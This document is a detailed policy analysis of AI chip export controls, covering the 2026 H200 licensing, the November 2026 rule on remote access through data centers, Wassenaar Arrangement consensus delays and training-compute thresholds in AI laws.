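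In the 1990s, controls were relaxed mainly because single processors in ordinary computers had passed thresholds meant for supercomputers. That explains little about the change in 2026. The H200 is a specialized data center chip, and the 2023 rule already exempted most consumer hardware. The number of license applications was not about to become unmanageable either, since the bureau expected the January rule to add only about 100 a year.

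A small leak matters less for AI chips than it did for the computers controlled in the 1990s. A weapons laboratory then needed only a handful of computers, so a small leak could defeat the control, but a company that wants to compete at the frontier of AI needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The 1995 Stanford study reported a view that a few thousand machines might be too many to track. By that standard the H200 could be called uncontrollable, since Nvidia may have sold around 2 million of them in the United States. Lewis cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. Smuggling on that scale is a serious leak, but it supplies far fewer chips than the January cap would allow.

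The second possible cause, Chinese chips becoming available, is more plausible. At the start of 2026, Huawei's best chip was the Ascend 910C, which Lewis puts at 60 percent of the H100's performance. If that ratio holds for TPP, the 910C has a TPP of about 9,500, twice the 4,800 threshold. An American chip with a TPP of 5,000 would then be no better than what China already had.

That could justify a threshold of about 9,500, but the administration chose 21,000. Lewis expected Huawei to match the H200 only at the end of 2027. Huawei's output was also limited. CNAS's average of several forecasts put its production in 2026 at 390,000 H200-equivalents, so filling the cap would have roughly tripled the computing power that Chinese companies could add that year. The 910C may not be fully Chinese, since many people believe the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made its processors in breach of the controls.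 *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that domestic chips had largely captured the Chinese market by August. Beijing's import limits helped them do so, so their market share is weak evidence that they were as good as the H200.

A change of policy best explains the looser controls. The H20 case is close to a controlled test, because the government banned the chip in April 2025 and agreed to license it by August, and neither the chip nor China's ability to replace it can have changed much in four months. The administration also asked for a share of the revenue, which would be a strange condition if it had thought the chips were impossible to control. It was lenient with China in other cases too. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off on restricting more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including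 DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

Unlike in the 1990s, the relaxation in 2026 kept the license requirement. When President Clinton raised the civilian threshold to 12,300 MTOPS, a Chinese company could buy any number of computers below it without a license. In 2026, every H200 sold to China still needs a license, and officials can stop approving licenses without writing a new rule. This makes the relaxation easier to reverse if it was a mistake, but it also gives companies less certainty and makes it easier for a president to trade the licenses for something else.

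### Fixed and trailing lines

The argument about the H200 reflects a disagreement about whether a chip threshold should rise as American chips improve. Officials can hold it fixed, so that the gap between American chips and the ones China may buy keeps growing, or they can raise it over time, keeping it a generation or two behind the frontier.

The Biden administration left the threshold unchanged as chips improved. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, rejected what he called the "sliding scale" approach of staying only a couple of generations ahead, and said he wanted "as large a lead as possible". When the first rule appeared, Nvidia's newest chip, the H100, had 3.3 times the threshold TPP. About two years later the B200 had 7.5 times the threshold, so the ratio had more than doubled.

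Lewis makes the same case against the H200 sales. Lewis argues that Chinese developers already have good researchers, plenty of data and more electricity than American developers, but lack computing power. On this view, each chip sold narrows the American lead, even though a better chip exists.

A fixed threshold also causes problems that grow over time. It eventually covers mass-market products, as it did with the RTX 4090. It also gives China a stronger reason to find substitutes as foreign chips pull further ahead, as one commenter warned the bureau in 2023. Once Huawei can make chips above the threshold, the threshold no longer limits the quality of chips China can use. It can still limit how many China gets, which, judging by the CNAS figures, was the more important effect in 2026.

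Supporters of a trailing line include Nvidia and the Trump administration. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of the H20 in 2025 by pointing out that it was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology. If they write their software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei has fewer customers and less money to improve its own chips. The January rule is much vaguer and refers only to the security benefits of American leadership in AI.

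This argument depends on the Chinese government letting companies buy the chips, and so far it mostly hasn't. Beijing rejected the H20 and then allowed in the H200 in small batches, explicitly to protect its own industry. Advocates of a trailing line can reply that the offer came too late, after three years of controls had persuaded China not to rely on American suppliers. They may be right, but then the policy needed to start before 2022. It is unlikely to work now unless the United States offers chips good enough to change Beijing's mind, which would be much closer to the frontier than the policy's rationale allows.

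The older argument that American companies need foreign sales to pay for research is also hard to apply to Nvidia. It was reasonable in 1998, when computer makers earned about half their revenue abroad, but Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. The company forecast $130 billion for the following quarter while assuming no sales of data center processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

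The case for a fixed threshold is stronger on the evidence so far, mainly because China still can't make enough chips. That could change within a few years if Huawei's production grows. The December 2024 memory controls probably affect the outcome more than whether the threshold for finished chips is 4,800 or 21,000.

The January rule has no schedule for raising its limits and doesn't tie them to the performance of new American chips. Nvidia is already shipping the generation after Blackwell. Unless officials revise the limits of 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s, the gap between them and the newest American chips will start widening again, though the limits are now higher than before.

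## Combining many permitted machines

The January 2026 limit of 21,000 TPP applies to a single chip, but companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. A limit on each unit works poorly if a buyer can get the same result by linking more units. Export controls on computers had this problem around 2000, when laboratories began building powerful machines out of ordinary ones. In November 2026 the United States addressed a similar problem with AI chips by limiting the total computing power a data center can provide to Chinese customers without a license.

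### Clusters of ordinary computers

A cluster is a group of computers networked to work on one problem. Goodman and colleagues left clusters out of their 1995 estimate of what governments could control. The omission mattered more as processors and networks improved.

According to GAO, by December 2000 people had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The threshold for China and Russia was then 28,000. Manufacturers were also about to sell a four-processor computer rated at about 24,000 MTOPS, which would need no license. Three of these computers would have a combined rating of about 72,000.

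Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India had the skills to build clusters. One Indian computing center was already advertising its own cluster design, although the Commerce Department had listed the center as a buyer that might divert products to weapons programs.

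The Clinton administration discussed clusters in its reports to Congress in 2000 but did not consider them when it set new thresholds. The Bush administration cited clusters as a reason to loosen controls. When it raised the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, it gave Congress evidence that many small computers could rival a supercomputer, according to IT World Canada's *GAO*. The evidence was a good reason to doubt that any threshold for single machines would work, but it did not justify choosing 190,000.

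### Why slow links mattered

Adding up the ratings of linked computers exaggerates what they can do together, because they have to exchange data. Some jobs, such as searching for an encryption key, need very little exchange. Each computer tries its own share of the possible keys and reports back only if it finds the right one. In a weather forecast, by contrast, each computer handles one block of the atmosphere and needs new figures from its neighbors after every time step.

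Suppose one computer takes 100 milliseconds (ms) to calculate a step of the forecast. The table shows what happens when many identical computers share the work, first on an ordinary network that takes 8 ms to exchange the results and then on a fast one that takes 0.5 ms. The figures are hypothetical.

| Computers | Arithmetic per step | Total on ordinary network | Total on fast network |
|---|---|---|---|
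| 50 | 2 ms | 10 ms (10 times as fast as one computer) | 2.5 ms (40 times) |
| 500 | 0.2 ms | 8.2 ms (12 times) | 0.7 ms (143 times) |

On the ordinary network, ten times as many computers ran the forecast only about a fifth faster. A country that could buy only small computers and ordinary networks was therefore still at a disadvantage for this kind of work.

Clusters were also hard to run. The Los Alamos officials said that operating one was harder than building it. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand.

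AI chips have much less of this problem because manufacturers design them to work in large groups, with fast links between them.

### Limits on a whole installation

A regulator can respond by applying the threshold to the whole installation instead of each machine. The American chip rules of October 2022 did this for supercomputers in China. They defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. An exporter needed a license even for many chips below the single-chip thresholds if it knew they were going into such a system.

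The space can hold 400 cabinets, each four feet wide, four feet deep and six and a half feet high. The volume condition was probably a proxy for fast links, since computers packed closely together can exchange data faster than scattered ones.

This definition suits scientific simulation better than AI. About 1,500 H200s reach 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, but tens of thousands of B300s would be needed, even though they are better AI chips. Whether a cluster of B300s is controlled therefore depends on the 32-bit figure.

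The supercomputer control also did not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, counted chips more broadly by giving countries and companies allocations of total TPP. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, chips approved for a company without its own allocation counted against the host country's. Under one license exception, exporters had to notify the bureau before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, according to JD Supra. That threshold equals about 200 H200s.

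### The November 2026 rule

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on November 19, 2026. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI", as a recent executive order requires.

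An exporter now needs a license to send controlled AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data center will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

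Several data centers count as one if their operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An operator that buys chips for other customers and later rents enough of them to Chinese companies to cross the threshold needs a license at that point. Operators that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one.

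Officials review these applications case by case. A Chinese company that wants to own the same chips in a data center in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, so the rules now treat renting more leniently than owning.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a security threat. The exemption has reporting requirements and applies only if the customer uses the computing power for nothing else, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

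A separate part of the rule requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the trained parameters of AI models.

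### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them are just enough to exceed the threshold. Dividing 12,000,000 by a bit length of 16 gives 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Training runs usually achieve well under half of the theoretical peak. At 40 percent, 90 days of training comes to

750,000 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek reported that training V3, one of the best freely downloadable models of late 2024, took about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H200. At that rate, a Chinese company at the threshold, with 758 chips, could train a similar model in about 153 days. With the more efficient training methods of 2026, the result would probably be better than V3.

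It would still be far from the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4 in 2025, more than 200 times what the threshold allows in 90 days. But a company could start from someone else's published model and use its computing power to improve that model or adapt it to a particular task, such as finding software flaws.

The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute, not how much it computes in total. A company that rented 757 H200s for a year would stay just below the threshold and could perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. If it trained with 8-bit numbers throughout, it could perform twice as many.

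### What the limit fixes and what it misses

Manufacturers can't escape an aggregate limit by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones that are each still controlled, because the limit applies to total computing power. It takes 2,404 A100s, 758 H200s or 334 B200s to exceed 12,000,000 TPP.

The limit still depends on the single-chip thresholds because the license requirement covers only chips on the control list. A data center could buy any number of H20s, which fall just below those thresholds, without a license under this control. About 5,070 H20s have a combined TPP of 12,000,000 and more than five times the memory bandwidth of 758 H200s, which would make them very useful for running models.

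An aggregate limit is more practical now than it would have been in 2000, when someone building a cluster could buy computers from several dealers, none of whom knew the total. Today, a group of 758 H200s needs roughly a megawatt of electricity, and the operator that rents it out keeps billing records showing who uses it.

The records are less helpful if a customer hides who owns it. Operators have to trace direct and indirect ownership, but a Chinese company could rent through a foreign firm with no obvious connection to it. The January rule (Federal Register, 2026) already requires Chinese buyers of licensed chips to screen remote users in a similar way, so the US government now relies on both operators and chip buyers to identify their own customers.

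It is also unclear whether an operator should count each Chinese customer separately or add them all together. The introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity", which suggests a separate count, while the law firm Morrison Foerster writes of computing power for "companies". If each customer counts separately, an operator could provide 10,000,000 TPP to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a license. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for the industry to raise in its comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

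The recommender exemption is hard to check because the same chips can train a recommender system one day and a language model the next. Officials told GAO in 2000 that even remote monitoring of a computer could not show what it was being used for. An operator that manages the customer's software can see more, but many customers rent bare machines and run their own software.

The rule has already cost companies business. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since November 19, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm also reports that Nvidia asked the companies it works with to stop sending AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and that banks have paused some lending for such projects. The license requirement for the five countries probably caused some of the delays and cancellations, so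 the total overstates the cost of the aggregate limit alone.

SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may respond by training models in China and running them abroad. They may have enough chips to do so, since *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At one megawatt per group of 758 H200s, that would be enough for about 1,500 groups. A limit on foreign data centers does not restrict the use of chips already in China.

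### How the limit could erode

Better chips won't erode an aggregate limit in the same way as a limit on each chip, because a data center will reach 12,000,000 TPP with fewer of them. But computing power will probably keep getting cheaper, and ordinary customers will then rent more of it. At $3 an hour each, 758 H200s would cost about $4.9 million to rent for 90 days, which a large bank or carmaker can already afford. As more such companies exceed the limit, officials will have more applications to review and will face pressure to raise it, as they did with computers in the 1990s.

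More efficient training has the opposite effect. If developers need fewer operations to train a dangerous model, officials would have to lower the threshold to keep the same protection. They could then face more applications from harmless customers while computing power below the threshold became more dangerous, and no single threshold would solve both problems.

Customers could also split their work between operators. A company could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators, each below the threshold, and have more than nine times the permitted computing power. To train one model on all 7,000 chips, it would have to send updates between data centers. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each update is about 200 GB, which takes at least 16 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If a training step takes 20 seconds, exchanging updates after every step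 nearly doubles the training time, while exchanging them once every 500 steps adds less than 1 percent.

Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that a method called DiLoCo could reduce communication by this much without making the model worse, although their largest model had only 400 million parameters. If the method works as well for large models, slow links will protect the aggregate limit much less than they protected the computer thresholds in 2000. The rule counts linked data centers together, but an operator cannot easily tell whether its customer is exchanging updates with chips in a competitor's building. Splitting the work is probably the most immediate threat to the limit, because it requires several rental contracts but no improvement in the chips.

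## Consensus and delay in the Wassenaar Arrangement

A threshold on the Wassenaar Arrangement's common control list changes only if all 42 member states agree, including Russia, whereas the United States could write its November 2026 data center rule alone. Since 2022 Russia has blocked several additions to the list, and the governments that wanted them have put similar controls on their own lists. When the members do agree on a change, it takes almost a year to reach European law.

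### From a proposal to national law

A parameter on the list changes in four steps:

1. A member government proposes new wording, such as a higher threshold, a new entry or a deletion.
2. The Experts Group, in which technical specialists represent their governments, discusses the proposal and tries to settle the text.
3. The plenary, a meeting of all the members, adopts the change if nobody objects.
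4. Each government writes the change into its own law.

Only the plenary can make decisions, according to NTI, and it normally meets once a year, in December. A proposal that members can't agree on in time usually has to wait for the next year's meeting.

Members don't publish their proposals, so outsiders can date only the last two steps, agreement and implementation. For example, members agreed at the plenary of December 4–5, 2024 to control the technology for making metal alloy powders used in high-performance 3D printing, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). The European Union's update to its control list took effect on November 15, 2025, 345 days after the plenary ended.

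Relaxing controls took just as long. On December 4, 2025, the plenary chair announced that members had removed controls on certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and lighting systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant (Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025)). The EU update for that year took effect 351 days later, on November 20, 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide from a trade software company. Britain planned to adopt the 2025 changes on December 1, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), which reproduces the government's notice.

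The table shows the last three rounds. The earlier EU dates come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

| Plenary ended | Commission adopted or announced the update | EU published it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2023 | September 5, 2024 | November 7, 2024 | 343 days |
| December 5, 2024 | September 8, 2025 | November 14, 2025 | 344 days |
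| December 4, 2025 | September 14, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | 350 days |

Each year the Commission took about nine months to prepare the text. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents EU governments, then had two months to object. All of this delay came after the Arrangement's members had agreed, so the consensus rule did not cause it.

The full delay from proposal to implementation is longer. If a government had proposed removing the temperature sensors in January 2025, European exporters would have waited almost 23 months to benefit. At the pace the Stanford study forecast for computers in the 1990s, a threshold that went through this procedure without objections could be out of date by a factor of nearly two by the time it took effect.

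Governments can move faster when a change matters to them. The United States adopted APP, the measure of computer performance, four months after the December 2005 plenary. It did not implement that plenary's changes to most other parts of the list until September 7, 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2005 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2006).

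Delays in relaxing a control leave exporters applying for licenses that their own governments consider pointless, while delays in tightening one give buyers months of public notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security avoided giving such notice of its 2022 chip rule because it feared stockpiling. Advance notice is a bigger problem for technical knowledge, such as how to make a metal powder, because a buyer who gets the knowledge before the control takes effect can use it indefinitely.

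### How long a drafting error lasts

Members also need consensus to correct their own mistakes. In December 2013 they added controls connected with "intrusion software", programs that get past a device's defenses to extract data or take control. Their main concern was companies selling spyware to repressive governments. But the wording also covered technical information about such programs, and security researchers routinely exchange that information when they report flaws to software makers in other countries.

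The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed an American version of the controls in 2015. Security companies objected so strongly that the bureau shelved it, and the United States asked the other members for better wording. In December 2017, after the error had been on the common list for four years, the members exempted the reporting of flaws and the response to cyberattacks. The American controls took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

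A single government can correct its own rules sooner. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) fixed errors in a September 2024 rule after 112 days. The EU can be slow even when no outsider can veto a change. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 26.6.2026* (2026) corrects mistakes in eight language versions of the EU list, some of them from an update published in January 2022. For almost four and a half years, an exporter using one of those versions could find a different rule from a competitor using the English one.

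### What Russia has blocked

Any member can veto any change to the list, including deletions and higher thresholds, and when a proposal fails the old text stays in force. Members can get around a blocked addition fairly easily, because a government may control more than the common list requires, but a blocked relaxation is harder to get around. If one member refused to raise the list's APP threshold for computers as ordinary computers approached it, for example, the others would have to keep requiring licenses for those computers or break their commitment. They could approve nearly every application, but exporters would still have to do the paperwork.

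Official and research sources agree that Russia has used its veto since invading Ukraine in 2022, but give few details. In the memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025), officials explain that the export control regimes made few list changes in 2024 because Russia's behavior had made agreement difficult. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's review of 2025, attributes Wassenaar's failure to agree on "several control list additions" to a Russian veto. The plenary chairs' statements for 2024 and 2025 mention neither the failed proposals nor who opposed them.

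The best evidence of what the blocked proposals contained is therefore the controls that other governments later adopted themselves, mainly on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced 3D printing. This evidence is imperfect because a government may add items to its national list that it never formally proposed to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Members have continued to update the common list, though *EU updates dual-use control list*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, could give the impression that it is frozen. Besides the powder technology, members agreed in 2024 to control sub-orbital spacecraft and their components, and they clarified entries on directed energy weapons and on coated wafers for chipmaking. In 2025 they updated the entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites, among others. Russia has evidently allowed a good deal of technical maintenance.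 Members were due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026, the arrangement's 30th anniversary year.

### The parallel lists

On September 6, 2024, the United States imposed controls that Wassenaar had not adopted on quantum, semiconductor and 3D printing items. They cover, for instance, quantum computers with 34 or more qubits, their basic units, if the error rate is low enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) requires a license to export these items to any country but makes an exception for countries with equivalent controls.

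An American company can ship a controlled quantum component without applying for a license if the buyer's country appears in the bureau's table for that component. If the buyer is in an allied country that hasn't adopted the control, the company has to apply, and officials presume they will approve the application. If the buyer is in China or Russia, officials presume they will refuse it. Allies that adopt the same parameters therefore gain mostly less paperwork and shorter waits. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum*, the first eligible countries were close allies in Western Europe, plus Australia and Japan.

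Several EU countries had also introduced their own controls. Hogan Lovells names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden, and notes that their control lists could differ in wording, legal form and coverage. A French company might then need a license for an item that a Belgian one could export freely. In January 2024 the European Commission called for uniform controls in all 27 member states.

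The European Commission may amend the EU list only "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that member states have accepted as members of the international regimes. This was a legal problem because Wassenaar itself had not adopted the controls. On May 23, 2025, the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", and the Commission treated these as sufficient. This is a generous reading of the law, similar to the US reinterpretation of the missile guidelines. No member state had much reason to challenge it, since all had agreed to the result.

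The Commission adopted the new list on September 8, 2025, and it took effect 176 days after the states' joint promise. The same regulation took about twice as long to carry out the December 2024 plenary decisions. But by then almost 22 months had passed since the Commission called for uniform controls, and the American rule was 14 months old. Although the EU had avoided the Russian veto, it still had to bring 27 governments together.

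The second round went more smoothly. The EU's November 2026 update combined the 2025 regime decisions with further commitments from member states, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update added equipment for making and inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chipmaking, and some advanced computing chips. Britain's changes, due 11 days later, covered the same broad fields. The British business department's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) described them as part of the country's "wider international commitments".

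### How closely the lists match

The numbering shows that officials worked from common material. The American codes for the new items have a 9 as their third character where the EU codes have a 5, so quantum computers are 4A906 on the American list and 4A506 on the EU's. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025) gives other EU codes that fit this pattern, such as 3B503 and 3C509, which match the American 3B903 and 3C909.

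Countries that use the same control codes may still set different thresholds. The United States requires only that a partner's controls "substantially align" with its own, and it decides eligibility item by item, which would be unnecessary if the partners' lists were identical. Partners also adopt controls at different times. New Zealand introduced its own controls on electronics, computers and materials processing on October 30, 2025 (University of Liège European Studies Unit, 2025), more than a year after the American rule.

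National control lists also remain in use within the EU. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published a new compilation of these lists in July 2026, and that any member state may require licenses for items on another's list. An exporter in the EU therefore can't rely on the common list alone. The national lists generally cover the same kinds of technology and often share a structure, but a company selling from several countries still has to check each one.

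### Consensus, parallel lists or a new body

Governments that are unhappy with the veto can accept it for the sake of wide agreement, act without Russia, or found a new organization.

The argument for consensus is that it extends controls to more countries. A Wassenaar decision commits 42 governments, including India, Turkey and South Africa, which might be reluctant to copy a list drawn up in Washington or Brussels. Members also brief other countries on each year's changes, and a list that rivals have agreed on is easier to present as a security measure than one written by a group of allies. American law likewise describes multilateral controls as the most effective kind, and it requires the government to keep seeking Wassenaar's agreement to items that the United States now controls unilaterally. SIPRI found no serious effort to dismantle the existing regimes in 2025, and took this as a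 sign that many states still value them.

Because the Wassenaar Arrangement requires consensus, revision takes nearly two years when everyone agrees and may never happen when one member objects. The count of 42 members also overstates the arrangement's strength because it includes Russia, whose promise to control quantum computers would mean little to governments that now refuse to sell Russia such equipment.

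Parallel lists are quicker to start. The United States put its 2024 rule into effect on the day it was published. The EU countries, the United States, Britain, Japan, Australia and New Zealand, 32 countries in all, have controls of this kind, though not all of them necessarily control every item. All except Cyprus belong to Wassenaar, where they make up almost three-quarters of the members. The absence of the other members matters little for some products. The leading makers of chipmaking equipment are in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, so a rule that covers those three countries restricts most of the supply. Their absence would matter much more for a product that Indian or Turkish companies made equally well.

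Parallel lists will probably work less well when a threshold needs raising. Quantum computers are improving, and a 34-qubit limit may eventually cover ordinary commercial machines. If Japan raised its limit alone, its controls might no longer count as equivalent, and its companies could lose easy access to American components. Each partner therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and they have no plenary at which they must decide together. The partners can easily add controls separately, but they will probably need some of the coordination that parallel lists were meant to avoid when they want to remove them.

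The law firm Arnold & Porter already calls the American arrangement a "new plurilateral control regime" in *Commerce implements export controls on semiconductor, additive manufacturing and quantum computing items*. The United States and its partners could go further and form a new body with a single control list and regular meetings to revise it. At first the list would bind roughly the same countries as the parallel lists do, so it would make controls more consistent but would not extend them much further.

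Whether a new body would be faster than Wassenaar depends on its voting rule. CoCom's members were mostly allies, but each had a veto, as Wassenaar's members do. Majority voting would remove the veto, but governments would then have to restrict their own companies after losing a vote, which few are likely to accept. Founding the body would also take time, since 27 months passed between CoCom's closure and the adoption of Wassenaar's basic document. An open break could also encourage Russia to block the technical updates it still allows.

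For now, combining the Wassenaar Arrangement with parallel controls is better than relying on either alone or on a new body. Wassenaar still maintains most of the control list and keeps its wider membership, while parallel controls cover the newest technologies. A new body would be worth creating if the partners' thresholds began to diverge, and the first attempt to relax one will be a good test of whether they do.

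## Training-compute thresholds for AI models

Lawmakers have also set thresholds for AI models, mostly in domestic safety laws rather than export controls. These thresholds are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The limits on chips and data centers measure speed, but training compute is a total, so a data center can reach the same figure in a year as one 52 times as fast reaches in a week.

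A developer can estimate the total before training starts. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token in the training text. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ that American lawmakers have used.

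### The thresholds and their status

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government on training plans, security and test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notification, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Duties began in August 2025 |
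| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Public safety documents and incident reports | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Public safety documents and incident reports | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| US export control on model weights (January 2025) | 10²⁶ | A license to send a closed model's trained parameters abroad | The government never enforced it and rescinded it in November 2026 |

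President Biden's 2023 order came first. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that companies had to tell the government about planned and ongoing training runs. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The order set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

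EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses "systemic risk". A provider can contest this by showing from the model's capabilities that it doesn't pose such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission can also designate models itself, according to its guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025). A provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The reason, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, is that companies allocate the computing power for a large training run well in advance. The Commission can enforce these rules from August 2, 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

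The two state laws add a test of company size. In California, any developer of a model above 10²⁶ must publish information about it and report serious safety incidents, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a full safety framework. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law.

The export control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule and did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) says the control was meant to keep the lead in AI among the United States and its allies. The remaining thresholds require developers to test and report, but none requires a government to refuse a sale.

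### Why 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that no policy had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over a higher or lower number. The EU comes closest to giving a reason. Its threshold stands in for "high-impact capabilities", which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

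That definition fits the models of the time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that Google used 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced that December, the same month EU negotiators agreed on the act. A threshold of 10²⁵ therefore covered almost only the few best models. The American figure was about five times GPT-4's training compute, and no known model had reached it. Biden's officials seem to have wanted notice of the next generation of models without regulating the current one.

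Cost may also have influenced the thresholds. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million. Both thresholds were high enough to exclude universities and most start-ups. But the estimates assume cheap chip rental and leave out salaries and failed experiments, and the tenfold difference in cost doesn't explain why either government chose its number. Like the 300 km missile limit, both thresholds are round numbers close to something officials already had in mind.

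### How many models cross them

In March 2023, GPT-4 was the only model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) counted more than 30 publicly announced models above that threshold, with about two a month announced during 2024. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) could still state that no known model exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. That same month, xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch estimates was trained with 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

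Two groups have forecast how quickly the number of models above the thresholds will grow. Kumar and Manning projected that the total computing power available for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and assumed that developers would keep dividing it between large and small training runs as they had from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) based its forecast on spending on the largest run and the number of notable models released each year. The ranges in the table are a 90 percent confidence interval for Kumar and Manning, and a conservative and an aggressive scenario for Epoch.

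| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | about 30 | about 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

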